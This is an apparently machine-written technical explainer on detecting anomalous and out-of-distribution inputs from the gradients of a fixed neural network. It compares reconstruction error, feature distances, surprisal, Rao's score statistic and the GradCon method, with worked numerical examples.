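# Detecting Anomalies from the Gradients of a Fixed Neural Network

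## Anomaly detection, gradients and the meaning of surprise

Anomaly detection means finding inputs unlike the normal data used to train a system. A detector gives each input a number, called an anomaly score, and uses it to rank inputs from normal to anomalous. When the system is a classifier or a generative model and the anomalous inputs come from a different source than the training data, researchers call them out-of-distribution, or OOD. Most anomaly scores use the values a neural network computes as it turns an input into an output. A smaller family of methods uses the gradient, which describes how the network's weights would have to change to fit the new input better and how steeply the fit would improve.

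*Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection* (Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with an autoencoder trained only on handwritten 0s and then given a 5. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. Like other neural networks, it chains together many multiplications and additions, with simple non-linear functions in between. The multipliers are its weights, and the autoencoder in the paper's experiments has 230,721 adjustable numbers in all. Training on 0s makes it good at copying curved strokes, so when given a 5 it reproduces the curves at the top and bottom but fails on the straight strokes in the middle.

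A loss function turns that failure into a number, commonly the average squared difference between the output and a target. An autoencoder's target is the input image, so it needs no labels. The parameter gradient contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. A derivative of 3 means that raising the weight by 0.001 would raise the loss by about 0.003. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in one backward pass, starting at the output and applying the chain rule layer by layer. Along the way, it computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each layer's output, known as the backpropagated error. Continuing the calculation back to the pixels gives the input gradient, which describes how the loss would change if the image changed and the weights stayed fixed.

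During training, the next step would be to move every weight slightly against its derivative to reduce the loss. The detector skips this step, so the weights stay the same for every image. It passes the 5 through the network, computes the loss, runs backpropagation and records what it needs from the gradient. Kwon and colleagues expect the 5 to produce a gradient that stands out, because training has already adjusted the weights to where, on average, changing them further would do little to improve the copies of 0s. The simplest score is the gradient's length, the square root of the sum of its squared derivatives. Other methods use its direction.

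### Reconstruction error and feature distance

Backpropagation adds a second pass through the network, so a gradient score is worth computing only if it improves on scores that need the forward pass alone. The cheapest of these is the loss that the autoencoder has already produced. Reconstruction error is the difference between an input $x$ and its copy $\hat{x}$, usually

$$E(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 .$$

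Reconstruction error measures what the network fails to copy, and using it as an anomaly score assumes that a network trained on normal data copies anomalies less accurately. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, explain geometrically why that assumption can fail. Suppose all normal data lie on two straight lines through the origin of a plane. A linear network that copies both lines perfectly must also copy every sum of a point on one line and a point on the other, and those sums fill the plane. An anomaly elsewhere in the plane then has a reconstruction error of zero. A non-linear network can avoid this, but ordinary training does not push it to, because the training loss covers only normal examples. In their experiment with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits, a 1 can fall in a region away from the normal data that the network still copies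 well. A network with too little capacity can instead give normal inputs high scores, because it discards details that distinguish one group of normal examples from another.

Feature distance uses the features $\phi(x)$ of an input instead of the copy. These are the numbers that an inner layer of the network outputs, often the last layer before a classifier's class scores. An input is suspicious if its features lie far from those of normal examples. The two standard ways of measuring this distance make different assumptions.

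The nearest-neighbour version stores the features of the training images. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, first scale each feature vector to length one, $z = \phi(x)/\|\phi(x)\|_2$, and then take the distance from the new vector to the $k$-th closest stored one:

$$r_k(x) = \|z - z_{(k)}\|_2 .$$

For a classifier trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the feature vectors have 512 entries and $k$ is 50. The method does not require the normal features to follow any particular distribution.

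The Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored examples with a summary: the mean $\hat\mu_c$ of the features in each class $c$, and one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that records how the features spread and vary together. In the form that Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, set out, the score (strictly a squared distance) is

$$d(x) = \min_c\; (\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c)^{T}\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c) .$$

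The inverse covariance puts directions on a common scale. A displacement of 10 along an independent direction adds 1 to the score if normal features have a standard deviation of 10 in that direction, and 100 if they have a standard deviation of 1. The formula assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Müller and Hein found that this assumption is badly wrong for some strong classifiers, whose feature vectors vary in length far more than a Gaussian would allow. Inputs with short vectors are then scored as normal regardless of their content, which is why plain black or single-colour images often go undetected. Scaling the vectors to length one before fitting the Gaussians largely fixes the problem.

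### Three meanings of surprise

The 5 can be called surprising to a network trained on 0s in several different senses. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) lists 18 mathematical definitions. Two of them are relevant here, and the size of the parameter gradient is another possible measure of surprise.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that a model gives to an observation: $s = -\log f(y)$. Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, base a general method on it. A surprisal of 13 means little by itself, so they convert it into the probability of a surprisal at least that large, and flag observations for which this probability is below a chosen threshold. For a single Gaussian, this is the familiar test of how many standard deviations an observation lies from the mean. More generally,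 surprisal and Mahalanobis distance rank observations identically when the density has one peak and is elliptically symmetric, but the rankings differ when it has several peaks. For example, if normal data form two equal clusters at −5 and +5, each with a standard deviation of 1, an observation at 0 is at the overall mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero. Yet its surprisal is about 13.4, compared with 1.6 for an observation in the middle of either cluster.

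Errors in the model have little effect on this method if the model still assigns low density to the regions where density is really low. Hyndman and Frazier's simplest estimate of the tail probability is the share of observed surprisals at least as large as the one in question, so it depends only on the order of the surprisals.

Reconstruction error is closely related to surprisal. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that squared prediction error rises strictly with surprisal when the predictive distribution is Gaussian with equal, independent spread in every direction. An autoencoder's error can therefore serve as a measure of surprisal, but the decoder rebuilds the image from a code that the encoder computed from that same image. The error thus measures how improbable the image is given its own code, and it can be small even when the image is very improbable overall.

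Bayesian surprise concerns what an observation does to an observer's beliefs. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, start with an observer who holds a probability distribution $P(M)$ over possible models $M$ of the world and updates it to $P(M|D)$ after seeing data $D$. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, from the old beliefs to the new:

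$$S(D) = \int P(M|D)\,\log\frac{P(M|D)}{P(M)}\,dM .$$

Bayesian surprise is zero when the data leave an observer's beliefs unchanged, however improbable the data are. Suppose an observer considers two hypotheses equally likely. An event with probability 0.001 under both has a surprisal of about 10 bits but a Bayesian surprise of zero, because it favours neither hypothesis. An event with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other has a surprisal of only 1 bit, but it moves the beliefs from 50–50 to 90–10, which is a Bayesian surprise of about 0.53 bits. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that Bayesian surprise is not a function of surprisal alone. Their definition puts the two distributions in the opposite order. In a stable environment, their version equals the average surprisal across the hypotheses minus the surprisal under their mixture, so it is large when the hypotheses give the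 observation very different probabilities.

Television static, which *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* discusses as the "snow-screen paradox", shows the difference between surprisal and Bayesian surprise. Each frame is a very improbable arrangement of pixels, so surprisal stays high. But a viewer who has watched a few frames learns almost nothing from the next one, so Bayesian surprise falls toward zero.

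Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes beliefs, which can be a drawback for anomaly detection. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) points out that as data accumulate, each new observation changes the beliefs less, so a rare and important one may hardly register. For example, under standard Bayesian updating, a single observation of the J particle would barely have shifted physicists' beliefs about particle lifespans. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) objects that Bayesian surprise is available only after the beliefs have changed, whereas an alarm meant to control learning has to come before they change.

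The parameter gradient describes the start of an update that a fixed network never undergoes. It loosely resembles Bayesian surprise, since both concern a change in the model and not only a mismatch with the data. But a fixed network has one set of weights, whereas the Bayesian observer has a distribution over many models. The gradient also gives the slope of the loss at the current weights, not the distance to better ones, which may be short even where the slope is steep, or long where it is gentle.

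So the same input can score high on one of the three quantities and low on another. If a fixed autoencoder receives an hour of television static, its gradients will be about as large at the end as at the start, because its weights have not changed. An observer who updates beliefs would have stopped being surprised long before then. A large error can also come with a small gradient. When a hidden unit outputs zero, the weights leading out of it get a derivative of zero, no matter how wrong the final image is. Whether gradient size follows surprisal in a given network depends on the loss, the architecture and the target.

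### Three kinds of image test

Researchers rarely have naturally occurring labelled anomalies, so they make them from existing image datasets. In the oldest method, they treat one class in a dataset as normal and the others as anomalies. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes this one-against-the-rest test as ubiquitous and gives the digit 0 against the digits 1 to 9 as its example. The usual datasets are MNIST (70,000 handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (ten kinds of fashion product) and CIFAR-10 (60,000 colour images of things such as planes, cats and trucks). Researchers train a new network with each class as the normal one and report the average of the ten runs. CIFAR-10 is by far the hardest because its classes share most of their edges and colours and differ mainly in what the pictures show.

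In the second kind of test, all of one dataset counts as normal and a different dataset supplies the anomalies. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 might be tested on house numbers from SVHN, a collection of street photographs, and one trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet might be tested on photographs of plants from iNaturalist. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023) standardised these pairings and split them by difficulty. For CIFAR-10, the "near" anomalies come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show distinct objects, and the "far" ones include SVHN, MNIST digits and photographs of textures. Far anomalies differ from the normal images in their low-level statistics as well as their content. A detector can therefore do well on SVHN using those statistics alone, so a good result there is weak evidence that it can detect near anomalies. *OpenOOD v1.5* also keeps separate anomalies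 for tuning, because earlier researchers had often chosen a detector's settings using the same images they tested it on.

Defect detection is closer to a real use. The standard collections, MVTec AD and VisA, contain photographs of manufactured items. The detector trains on flawless examples and must then pick out damaged ones, and usually mark the damaged pixels as well. Most of a defective item looks normal, so a score for the whole image can miss a scratch. *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (Barusco, Borsatti and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods into those that reconstruct the image and those that compare features, and describes feature comparison as dominant in recent years. Two such methods apply the feature distances discussed earlier to parts of an image. PatchCore, a widely used system, compares each patch with its nearest neighbours among stored normal patches,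 and PaDiM applies the Mahalanobis distance at each position in the image.

### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC and FPR95 summarise how well a score separates anomalies from normal inputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the score tends to rank normal inputs above anomalies. FPR95 is the share of anomalies accepted as normal when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better.

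Suppose 20 normal images have the scores 1, 2, ..., 20, and five anomalies have the scores 10.5, 17.5, 20.5, 24 and 30. There are 100 ways to pair an anomaly with a normal image. The first anomaly scores higher than 10 of the normal images, the second higher than 17, and the other three higher than all 20. The anomaly has the higher score in 87 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.87. Accepting 95% of the normal images means accepting 19 of them, which puts the threshold between 19 and 20. Two of the five anomalies score below it, so FPR95 is 40%.

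AUROC can improve while FPR95 gets worse. If all five anomalies scored 18.5, each would beat 18 normal images and AUROC would rise to 0.90, but all five would fall below the threshold and FPR95 would be 100%. Both figures depend only on the order of the scores, so replacing every score with its square root or logarithm changes neither. Neither figure reflects how rare anomalies are in use. If one input in 1,000 is an anomaly, a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs still raises about 50 false alarms for each anomaly it could catch.

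Papers also differ in which group they call "positive". Sun and colleagues treat normal inputs as positive, which gives the definition of FPR95 above. Zhang and colleagues treat anomalies as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of anomalies. In the first example, that means catching all five anomalies. A threshold just below 10.5 does this but also flags 10 of the 20 normal images, so the same scores give 50% instead of 40%.

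## Why the size of a gradient can register surprise

Training lowers the average loss over the normal examples. At a minimum of that average, no small change to the weights lowers it further, so with $N$ training examples and losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_w L_i(w) = 0 .$$

Each training example's gradient shows how changing the parameters would help the model fit that example. In a trained model, the changes that would help some examples cancel the changes that would help others. The model was not trained on an unfamiliar input, so fitting it may take a larger change. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) compare such an input to an outlier in a linear regression, which moves the fitted line much more than another ordinary point would. They expect the loss of a well-trained model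 to be nearly flat around its weights for training data and steep for unfamiliar data.

This argument is weakest where it moves from the average gradient to the gradient of a single example. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and predicts $w$ for every value, and the training values are −10 and 10. With the loss $\tfrac12(x-w)^2$, the best weight is 0. The two gradients there are 10 and −10, which average to zero although neither is small. A new value of 0 is an anomaly, far from both training values, yet its gradient is zero.

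The loss of a large network does not reliably become flat during training either. Faghri, Duvenaud and colleagues (2020) found in *A Study of Gradient Variance in Deep Learning* that the variance of the gradients rises during training on common benchmarks. Even the average gradient may not shrink. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) reports experiments in which its length fell for a CIFAR-10 classifier and the language model BERT, hardly fell for the language model GPT-2, and rose on ImageNet while the loss was still improving.

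A ratio called the gradient noise scale compares the spread of single-example gradients with their average. In the simple form that Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, use, it is

$$B = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{\|G\|^2},$$

where $G$ is the average gradient and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ the total variance of single gradients around it. The mean squared length of a single gradient is $\|G\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$. If $B$ is 1,000, a typical single gradient is therefore about 32 times as long as the average one. A network that fits every training example perfectly does have a small gradient on each of them, but the normal inputs a detector meets in use are new.

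De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, ran into the problem with recorded vehicle movements. They removed one kind of driving, such as left turns, from the Argoverse dataset, trained a network on the rest and tested it on what they had removed. The unfamiliar manoeuvres often gave smaller gradients than the familiar ones. The researchers suspect that training had not converged, because the loss was still high at the end. They nevertheless report AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.79 on these tests, which is hard to explain unless they treated smaller gradients as more anomalous. A user without known anomalies would have no reason to interpret the gradients that way.

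### How fast the loss would fall

Even where anomalies do have larger gradients, gradient size is not a measure of how badly the network fits an input. Let $g$ be the parameter gradient for one input, and move the weights against it by a small step of size $\eta$. The loss becomes

$$L(w-\eta g) \;\approx\; L(w) - \eta\,\|g\|^2 + \tfrac12\,\eta^2\, g^{T} H g ,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives and describes how the slope itself changes. When $\eta$ is small enough, the last term hardly matters and the loss falls by about $\eta\|g\|^2$. With $\eta = 0.001$, a gradient of length 2 promises a reduction of 0.004, and one of length 20 a reduction of 0.4. The squared norm is thus the rate at which the network would begin to learn the input.

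Two inputs that the network fits equally badly can differ greatly in this rate. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12 a(w-w^*)^2$, where $w^*$ is the weight that would fit the input perfectly and $a$ is the curvature. If $a = 1$ and the weight is 10 away from $w^*$, the loss is 50 and the gradient has length 10. If $a = 100$ and the weight is 1 away, the loss is also 50, but the gradient has length 100. One step with $\eta = 0.001$ lowers the loss by about 0.1 in the first case and 9.5 in the second. A gradient score would rank the second input as far more anomalous, although the weight needs to move only a tenth as far to fit it perfectly.

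Dividing the squared gradient by the curvature removes the discrepancy. The result is 100 in both cases, twice the loss that refitting would remove. Rao's score statistic, described below, makes a similar correction for models that assign probabilities.

### One layer: error times input

The gradient of a single layer has a simple form. Suppose the layer multiplies its input vector $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give the output $y = Wh$, and let $\delta$ be the backpropagated error at $y$. The weight $W_{kl}$ affects only output $k$, and does so in proportion to input $l$. By the chain rule, as Rochette, Manoel and Tramel (2019), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks*, write it out,

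$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{kl}} = \delta_k\, h_l , \qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla_W L = \delta\, h^{T} .$$

This is an outer product, a table containing every entry of $\delta$ times every entry of $h$. Its squared length is the sum of all the squared products, and that sum factorises:

$$\|\nabla_W L\|^2 = \sum_{k,l}\delta_k^2\, h_l^2 = \|\delta\|^2\,\|h\|^2 .$$

For example, $\delta = (3,4)$ has length 5 and $h = (1,2,2)$ has length 3. The six derivatives are 3, 6, 6, 4, 8 and 8, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 15, or $5 \times 3$. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) proposed the formula to compute the norm for every example in a batch without building a separate weight gradient for each.

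The identity means that a gradient can be large for two unrelated reasons, a large error or a large input to the layer. In the first layer, the input $h$ is the image itself, so a bright image gets a larger gradient than a dark one with the same backpropagated error.

Most of the information in the gradient's size may come from the error alone. *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018), a paper on choosing which examples to train on, argues that common ways of initialising weights and normalising activations keep the other factors in the gradient norm from varying much between examples. It uses the error at the network's final layer as an upper bound on the whole gradient norm, up to a constant, because this error takes little compute to calculate. Where this works well, a detector could skip most of the backward pass.

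Convolutional layers, which most image networks use, do not factorise so neatly. They apply the same weights at many positions, so the gradient is a sum of outer products, one for each position $t$:

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_t \delta_t\, h_t^{T}, \qquad \|\nabla_W L\|^2 = \sum_{t,u} (\delta_t\cdot\delta_u)(h_t\cdot h_u) ,$$

where $h_t$ is the patch of input that the weights meet at position $t$. Terms from different positions can reinforce or cancel each other. If two patches are identical and the errors there are equal and opposite, their joint contribution is zero however large the errors are. A repeated texture that an autoencoder copies too brightly in one place and too darkly in another could lose part of its gradient in this way. Gray and colleagues give the corresponding formula for language models, where the sum runs over positions in the text.

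Computing a separate gradient for each image also takes time, because standard software returns only the sum or average of the gradients over a batch. Rochette and colleagues timed 20 batches of 16 images on AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier. Ordinary batch gradients took 0.75 seconds. Separate gradients took 30 seconds when the images were processed one at a time, and 2.0 seconds with the method Rochette and colleagues developed.

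### An autoencoder with two pixels

A small autoencoder shows how these factors affect the ranking of inputs. Its images have two pixels, $x = (x_1, x_2)$, and its code is a single number. The encoder and decoder share the weights $w = (1,0)$, so the code is $z = w\cdot x = x_1$ and the copy is $wz = (x_1, 0)$. Normal images lie along the horizontal axis, and the trained network copies them exactly. For any image, the part it fails to copy is the residual $r = x - wz = (0, x_2)$.

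With half the squared reconstruction error as the loss, the parameter gradient is

$$\nabla_w L = -z\,r .$$

In general, the gradient has a second term, $-(r\cdot w)\,x$, because $w$ also determines the code. This term is zero here because the residual is perpendicular to $w$. The norm of the gradient is therefore the size of the code times the size of the residual, which is the same identity as in the one-layer case.

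| Input | Code $z$ | Squared reconstruction error | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.1) | 2 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| (100, 0) | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| (100, 0.1) | 100 | 0.01 | 10 |

From (2, 0.1) to (2, 1), the gradient grows tenfold as the input moves off the axis, as hoped. But (0, 3) has the largest reconstruction error in the table and a gradient of zero. Its code is zero, so the derivative with respect to the decoder weights is also zero. A detector that used only the gradient norm would give this input the lowest possible anomaly score.

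The weights could change to fit (0, 3), but the loss would fall too slowly at first to affect the first derivative. Turning $w$ by 0.1 radians lowers the loss for (2, 1) from 0.50 to 0.32, but lowers the loss for (0, 3) only from 4.50 to 4.46.

Neither score detects the input (100, 0). The network copies it perfectly, so the reconstruction error is zero and so is the gradient. The linear network discussed earlier also copies some anomalies perfectly, and *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that this can happen even far from all normal data. The gradient is more useful at (100, 0.1), where it is 50 times as large as at (2, 0.1) although the reconstruction errors are equal. It is larger because it depends on the residual multiplied by the code, and the code is much larger at (100, 0.1).

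Adding biases to the decoder is a minor change that would fix the failure at (0, 3). A bias is an adjustable constant that most layers add to each output. Goodfellow treats it as a weight attached to a constant input of 1. With all the biases at zero, the gradient norm would become $\|r\|\sqrt{z^2+1}$. That gives 3 for (0, 3) and about 2.2 for (2, 1), which reverses their order. The gradient with respect to the biases is the residual with its sign changed, so this fix adds the reconstruction error back into the score.

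### Fisher information and Rao's score statistic

Raw gradient lengths are not comparable, as the shallow and steep losses above showed. Statistics has an older solution for models that assign each input a probability density $p_\theta(x)$ with parameters $\theta$. If the loss is the surprisal, $-\log p_\theta(x)$, its gradient with respect to the parameters is $-\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$. Statisticians call the log-likelihood gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$, the "score", which is unrelated to "anomaly score".

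For inputs that the model itself generates, the log-likelihood gradient averages exactly zero:

$$\int p_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\,dx = \int \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x)\,dx = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0 .$$

This is true even of an untrained model. What training contributes is to make the normal data resemble the model's own samples. Individual gradients still vary around zero, and the Fisher information matrix records by how much:

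$$F = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\!\left[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\;\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)^{T}\right] .$$

Its diagonal holds the mean squared derivative for each parameter, and the other entries show which derivatives tend to rise and fall together. In 1948 the statistician C. R. Rao used it to put the gradient on a common scale:

$$R(x) = \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)^{T}\, F^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x) .$$

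Rao's statistic $R$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the gradient from zero. If $F$ is invertible, the average of $R$ over the model's own samples is exactly the number of parameters. We can therefore use $R$ to judge an individual gradient, not just the average. Normal gradients need not be small, because $F$ gives the size to expect.

*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) compares Rao's statistic with three other tests of whether a model suits new data. The likelihood ratio measures how much refitting the model to the new data would lower the surprisal. The Wald statistic measures how far the parameters would move, and the more recent "gradient statistic" multiplies that movement by the gradient. All three need the refitted parameters. Bergamin and colleagues tried to obtain them with a few optimisation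 steps on the new input, but the updates were too unstable to use. Rao's statistic needs only the gradient at the existing parameters, which a fixed network can supply. Replacing $F$ with the identity matrix reduces the statistic to the squared gradient norm. Large networks need some such approximation because the full matrix is too big to store.

In the simplest case the statistic agrees with surprisal. Let the model be a Gaussian with known standard deviation $\sigma$ and an adjustable mean $\mu$. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $\mu$ is $(x-\mu)/\sigma^2$, and the Fisher information is $1/\sigma^2$, so

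$$R(x) = \frac{(x-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} = z^2 ,$$

where $z$ now stands for the z-score, the number of standard deviations between $x$ and the mean. An observation 30 above the mean when $\sigma = 10$ has a derivative of 0.3, and one 3 above the mean when $\sigma = 1$ has a derivative of 3. They are equally unusual, and $R$ is 9 for both. The surprisal is $z^2/2$ plus a constant, so $R$ is twice the excess of the surprisal over its lowest value. The gradient adds nothing to the ranking here.

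The agreement ends when the adjustable parameter is a scale. Take a Gaussian in $d = 1{,}000$ dimensions with known means, independent coordinates and one adjustable factor $\sigma$ that stretches all of them together. Let $S$ be the sum of the 1,000 squared z-scores. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $\sigma$ is $(S-d)/\sigma$ and the Fisher information is $2d/\sigma^2$, which gives

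$$R(x) = \frac{(S-d)^2}{2d} .$$

For inputs drawn from the model, $S$ averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45, and $R$ averages 1. At the peak of the density, every z-score is zero, so $S = 0$ and $R = 500$.

The peak has the lowest surprisal of any point, 500 natural-log units below a typical sample. But its gradient is very atypical, as much as that of a point with $S = 2{,}000$. The gradient reflects that the scale is wrong for this input, since a narrower Gaussian would give it a much higher density.

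It is reasonable for the gradient to mark the peak as unusual, because samples almost never fall near it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) explains that typical samples of a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions lie at a distance of about $\sqrt d$ from the mean, which is nearly 32 when $d$ is 1,000. The density is highest at the centre, but the region around it has too little volume to contain many samples. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) draws the same conclusion about the peak, but cautions that outside simple cases such as independent coordinates, it is hard to say which inputs are typical in this sense.

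The result also depends on which parameters are adjustable. If only the 1,000 means are adjustable, Rao's statistic equals $S$. As Bergamin and colleagues point out, it is then zero at the peak and fails to detect that point. If the scale is adjustable too, the statistic becomes $S + (S-d)^2/(2d)$. The peak then gets 500 and a typical sample about 1,001, so the peak still looks less surprising than ordinary data. The scale's contribution is larger at the peak, but the contribution from the 1,000 means outweighs it. In a network with millions of weights, the other derivatives can outweigh a useful one in the same way, which is a reason to be wary of a single norm over all of them.

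### Three choices that define a detector

Gradient-based detectors differ in which target they use to compute the loss, what they differentiate the loss with respect to, and which property of the gradient they score.

The choice of target can reverse what a large gradient means. A classifier turns its class scores into probabilities $p$, and with the usual cross-entropy loss the backpropagated error at those scores is $p - t$, where $t$ is the target distribution. If a classifier with ten classes is almost certain of one, the error is close to zero when the target is the predicted label, but its length is about 0.95 when the target is the uniform distribution. If the classifier instead spreads its probability evenly, the two values swap. GradNorm, a detector described in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), uses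 the uniform target, so normal images should have the larger gradients.

Some tasks have no obvious target at test time. When a model predicts where a car will go, for example, the true path is not yet known. De Vita and colleagues therefore keep the trained encoder fixed and add a decoder that predicts the second half of the observed path from the first half. They tested this on Shifts, a driving dataset whose anomalies come from new cities and new weather. With the second half as the target, the gradient at the decoder's last layer gave an AUROC of 0.713. When the target was the whole observed path, as in an ordinary autoencoder, it gave 0.506, hardly better than chance.

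In the same experiment, the AUROC also depended on which variable the gradient was taken with respect to. The loss alone gave 0.510, the gradient with respect to all the weights gave 0.587, and the gradient with respect to the encoder's output gave 0.602. The best result, 0.713, came from the gradient with respect to the last layer's inputs, so the best score was the size of a backpropagated error, not of a parameter gradient. The ranking also depends on the target. For the autoencoder, the gradient with respect to all the weights did best, at 0.573.

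A detector can also differentiate with respect to the input. *SCOPED* (2025) does this with a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise and thereby estimates the input gradient of the log-density. Its statistic divides the squared input gradient by the curvature of the log-density with the sign reversed:

$$T(x) = \frac{\|\nabla_x\log p(x)\|^2}{-\mathrm{tr}\left(\nabla_x^2\log p(x)\right)} .$$

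For the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian this equals $S/d$, which is about 1 for typical points and 0 at the peak. Rao's statistic for the shared scale is $\tfrac{d}{2}(T-1)^2$, so in this example the input gradient and its curvature carry the same information as the parameter gradient. Real data are not Gaussian, and their typical $T$ need not be 1. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that in practice $T$ is still consistent across normal inputs and shifts for foreign ones.

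Most of the examples so far have scored a gradient's size and ignored its direction. Bergamin and colleagues give a case where size alone can't separate anomalies from normal inputs. The model is a standard Gaussian with adjustable means, and the anomalies are Gaussian samples whose coordinates all happen to be positive. The log-likelihood gradient is then the input itself, and an anomaly's gradient has the same distribution of lengths as a normal one. But in 1,000 dimensions, an anomaly's gradient lies about 37 degrees from the line along which all coordinates are equal, whereas a normal gradient is nearly at right angles to that line. A score based on size can still detect this difference if gradients are added in pairs, because the gradients of two anomalies reinforce each other. The squared length of their sum is about 3,270, compared with 2,000 for two normal inputs.

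Dauncey and colleagues nevertheless prefer the gradient's size to its direction. The average gradient is close to zero near a minimum, so they expect the directions of normal gradients to vary too widely to be a good reference. Kwon and colleagues instead compare each new gradient with the average direction seen during training. They support this choice with an argument from the Fisher kernel, which measures similarity between inputs by their log-likelihood gradients.

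The objection is weaker for detectors that do not differentiate a loss. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) differentiates the classifier's highest class score, and the resulting gradients need not average zero after training. In well-trained classifiers, these gradients tend to point in similar directions for inputs of the same class. After subtracting the overall average gradient, GradPCA scores a new input by the fraction of its gradient's length that lies in the space spanned by the class averages.

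A detector can also measure the distance from a new gradient to a set of normal ones, which reflects both size and direction. The nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis methods used for features apply here too. But a full parameter gradient has one entry for every weight in the network, so the detector has to select or compress entries before it can store many examples.

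## An autoencoder trained to align its gradients: GradCon

The simplest way to judge a new gradient is to compare it with the average of earlier ones. GradCon, short for "gradient constraint", keeps one average gradient for each layer of an autoencoder's decoder and gives a new image a high anomaly score if its gradient points in a different direction. Kwon and colleagues published the method in 2020 and believed it was the first to represent anomalies with parameter gradients. Its accuracy is now of historical interest because newer CIFAR-10 detectors, such as those compared in *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks* (2025), build on features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network. GradCon is still useful to study because Kwon and colleagues compared gradients directly with reconstruction error, using autoencoders of the same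 design.

### How GradCon trains and scores

Ordinary training gives the gradients of different normal images no particular reason to point the same way, so GradCon adds a penalty for misalignment. At training step $k$, the autoencoder copies the images, and backpropagation gives the gradient of the reconstruction error $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the weights $\phi_i$ of each decoder layer $i$. The weights do not change yet. First, GradCon compares each layer's gradient with $\bar g_i^{\,k-1}$, the average of that layer's gradients over all earlier steps. The comparison uses cosine similarity,

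$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} ,$$

which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The gradient loss is the average similarity over the $n$ decoder layers, with its sign changed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{grad} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\!\left(\bar g_i^{\,k-1},\; \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \phi_i}\right) .$$

The full training loss is $J = \mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{grad}$, with $\alpha = 0.03$. A further backward pass differentiates $J$ before the weights are updated. Because $\mathcal{L}_{grad}$ already contains a gradient, this pass involves second derivatives of the reconstruction error, so training requires more computation. The gradient of $J$ is then included in the running average. The penalty applies only to the decoder's gradients.

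After training, the weights and the averages stay fixed. The anomaly score of a new image is

$$A(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{grad}(x), \qquad \beta = 4\alpha = 0.12 .$$

Suppose one image has a reconstruction error of 0.020 and an average cosine of 0.5, and another has an error of 0.010 and an average cosine of 0.1. Their scores are −0.040 and −0.002, so the second image counts as more anomalous even though its reconstruction error is half as large.

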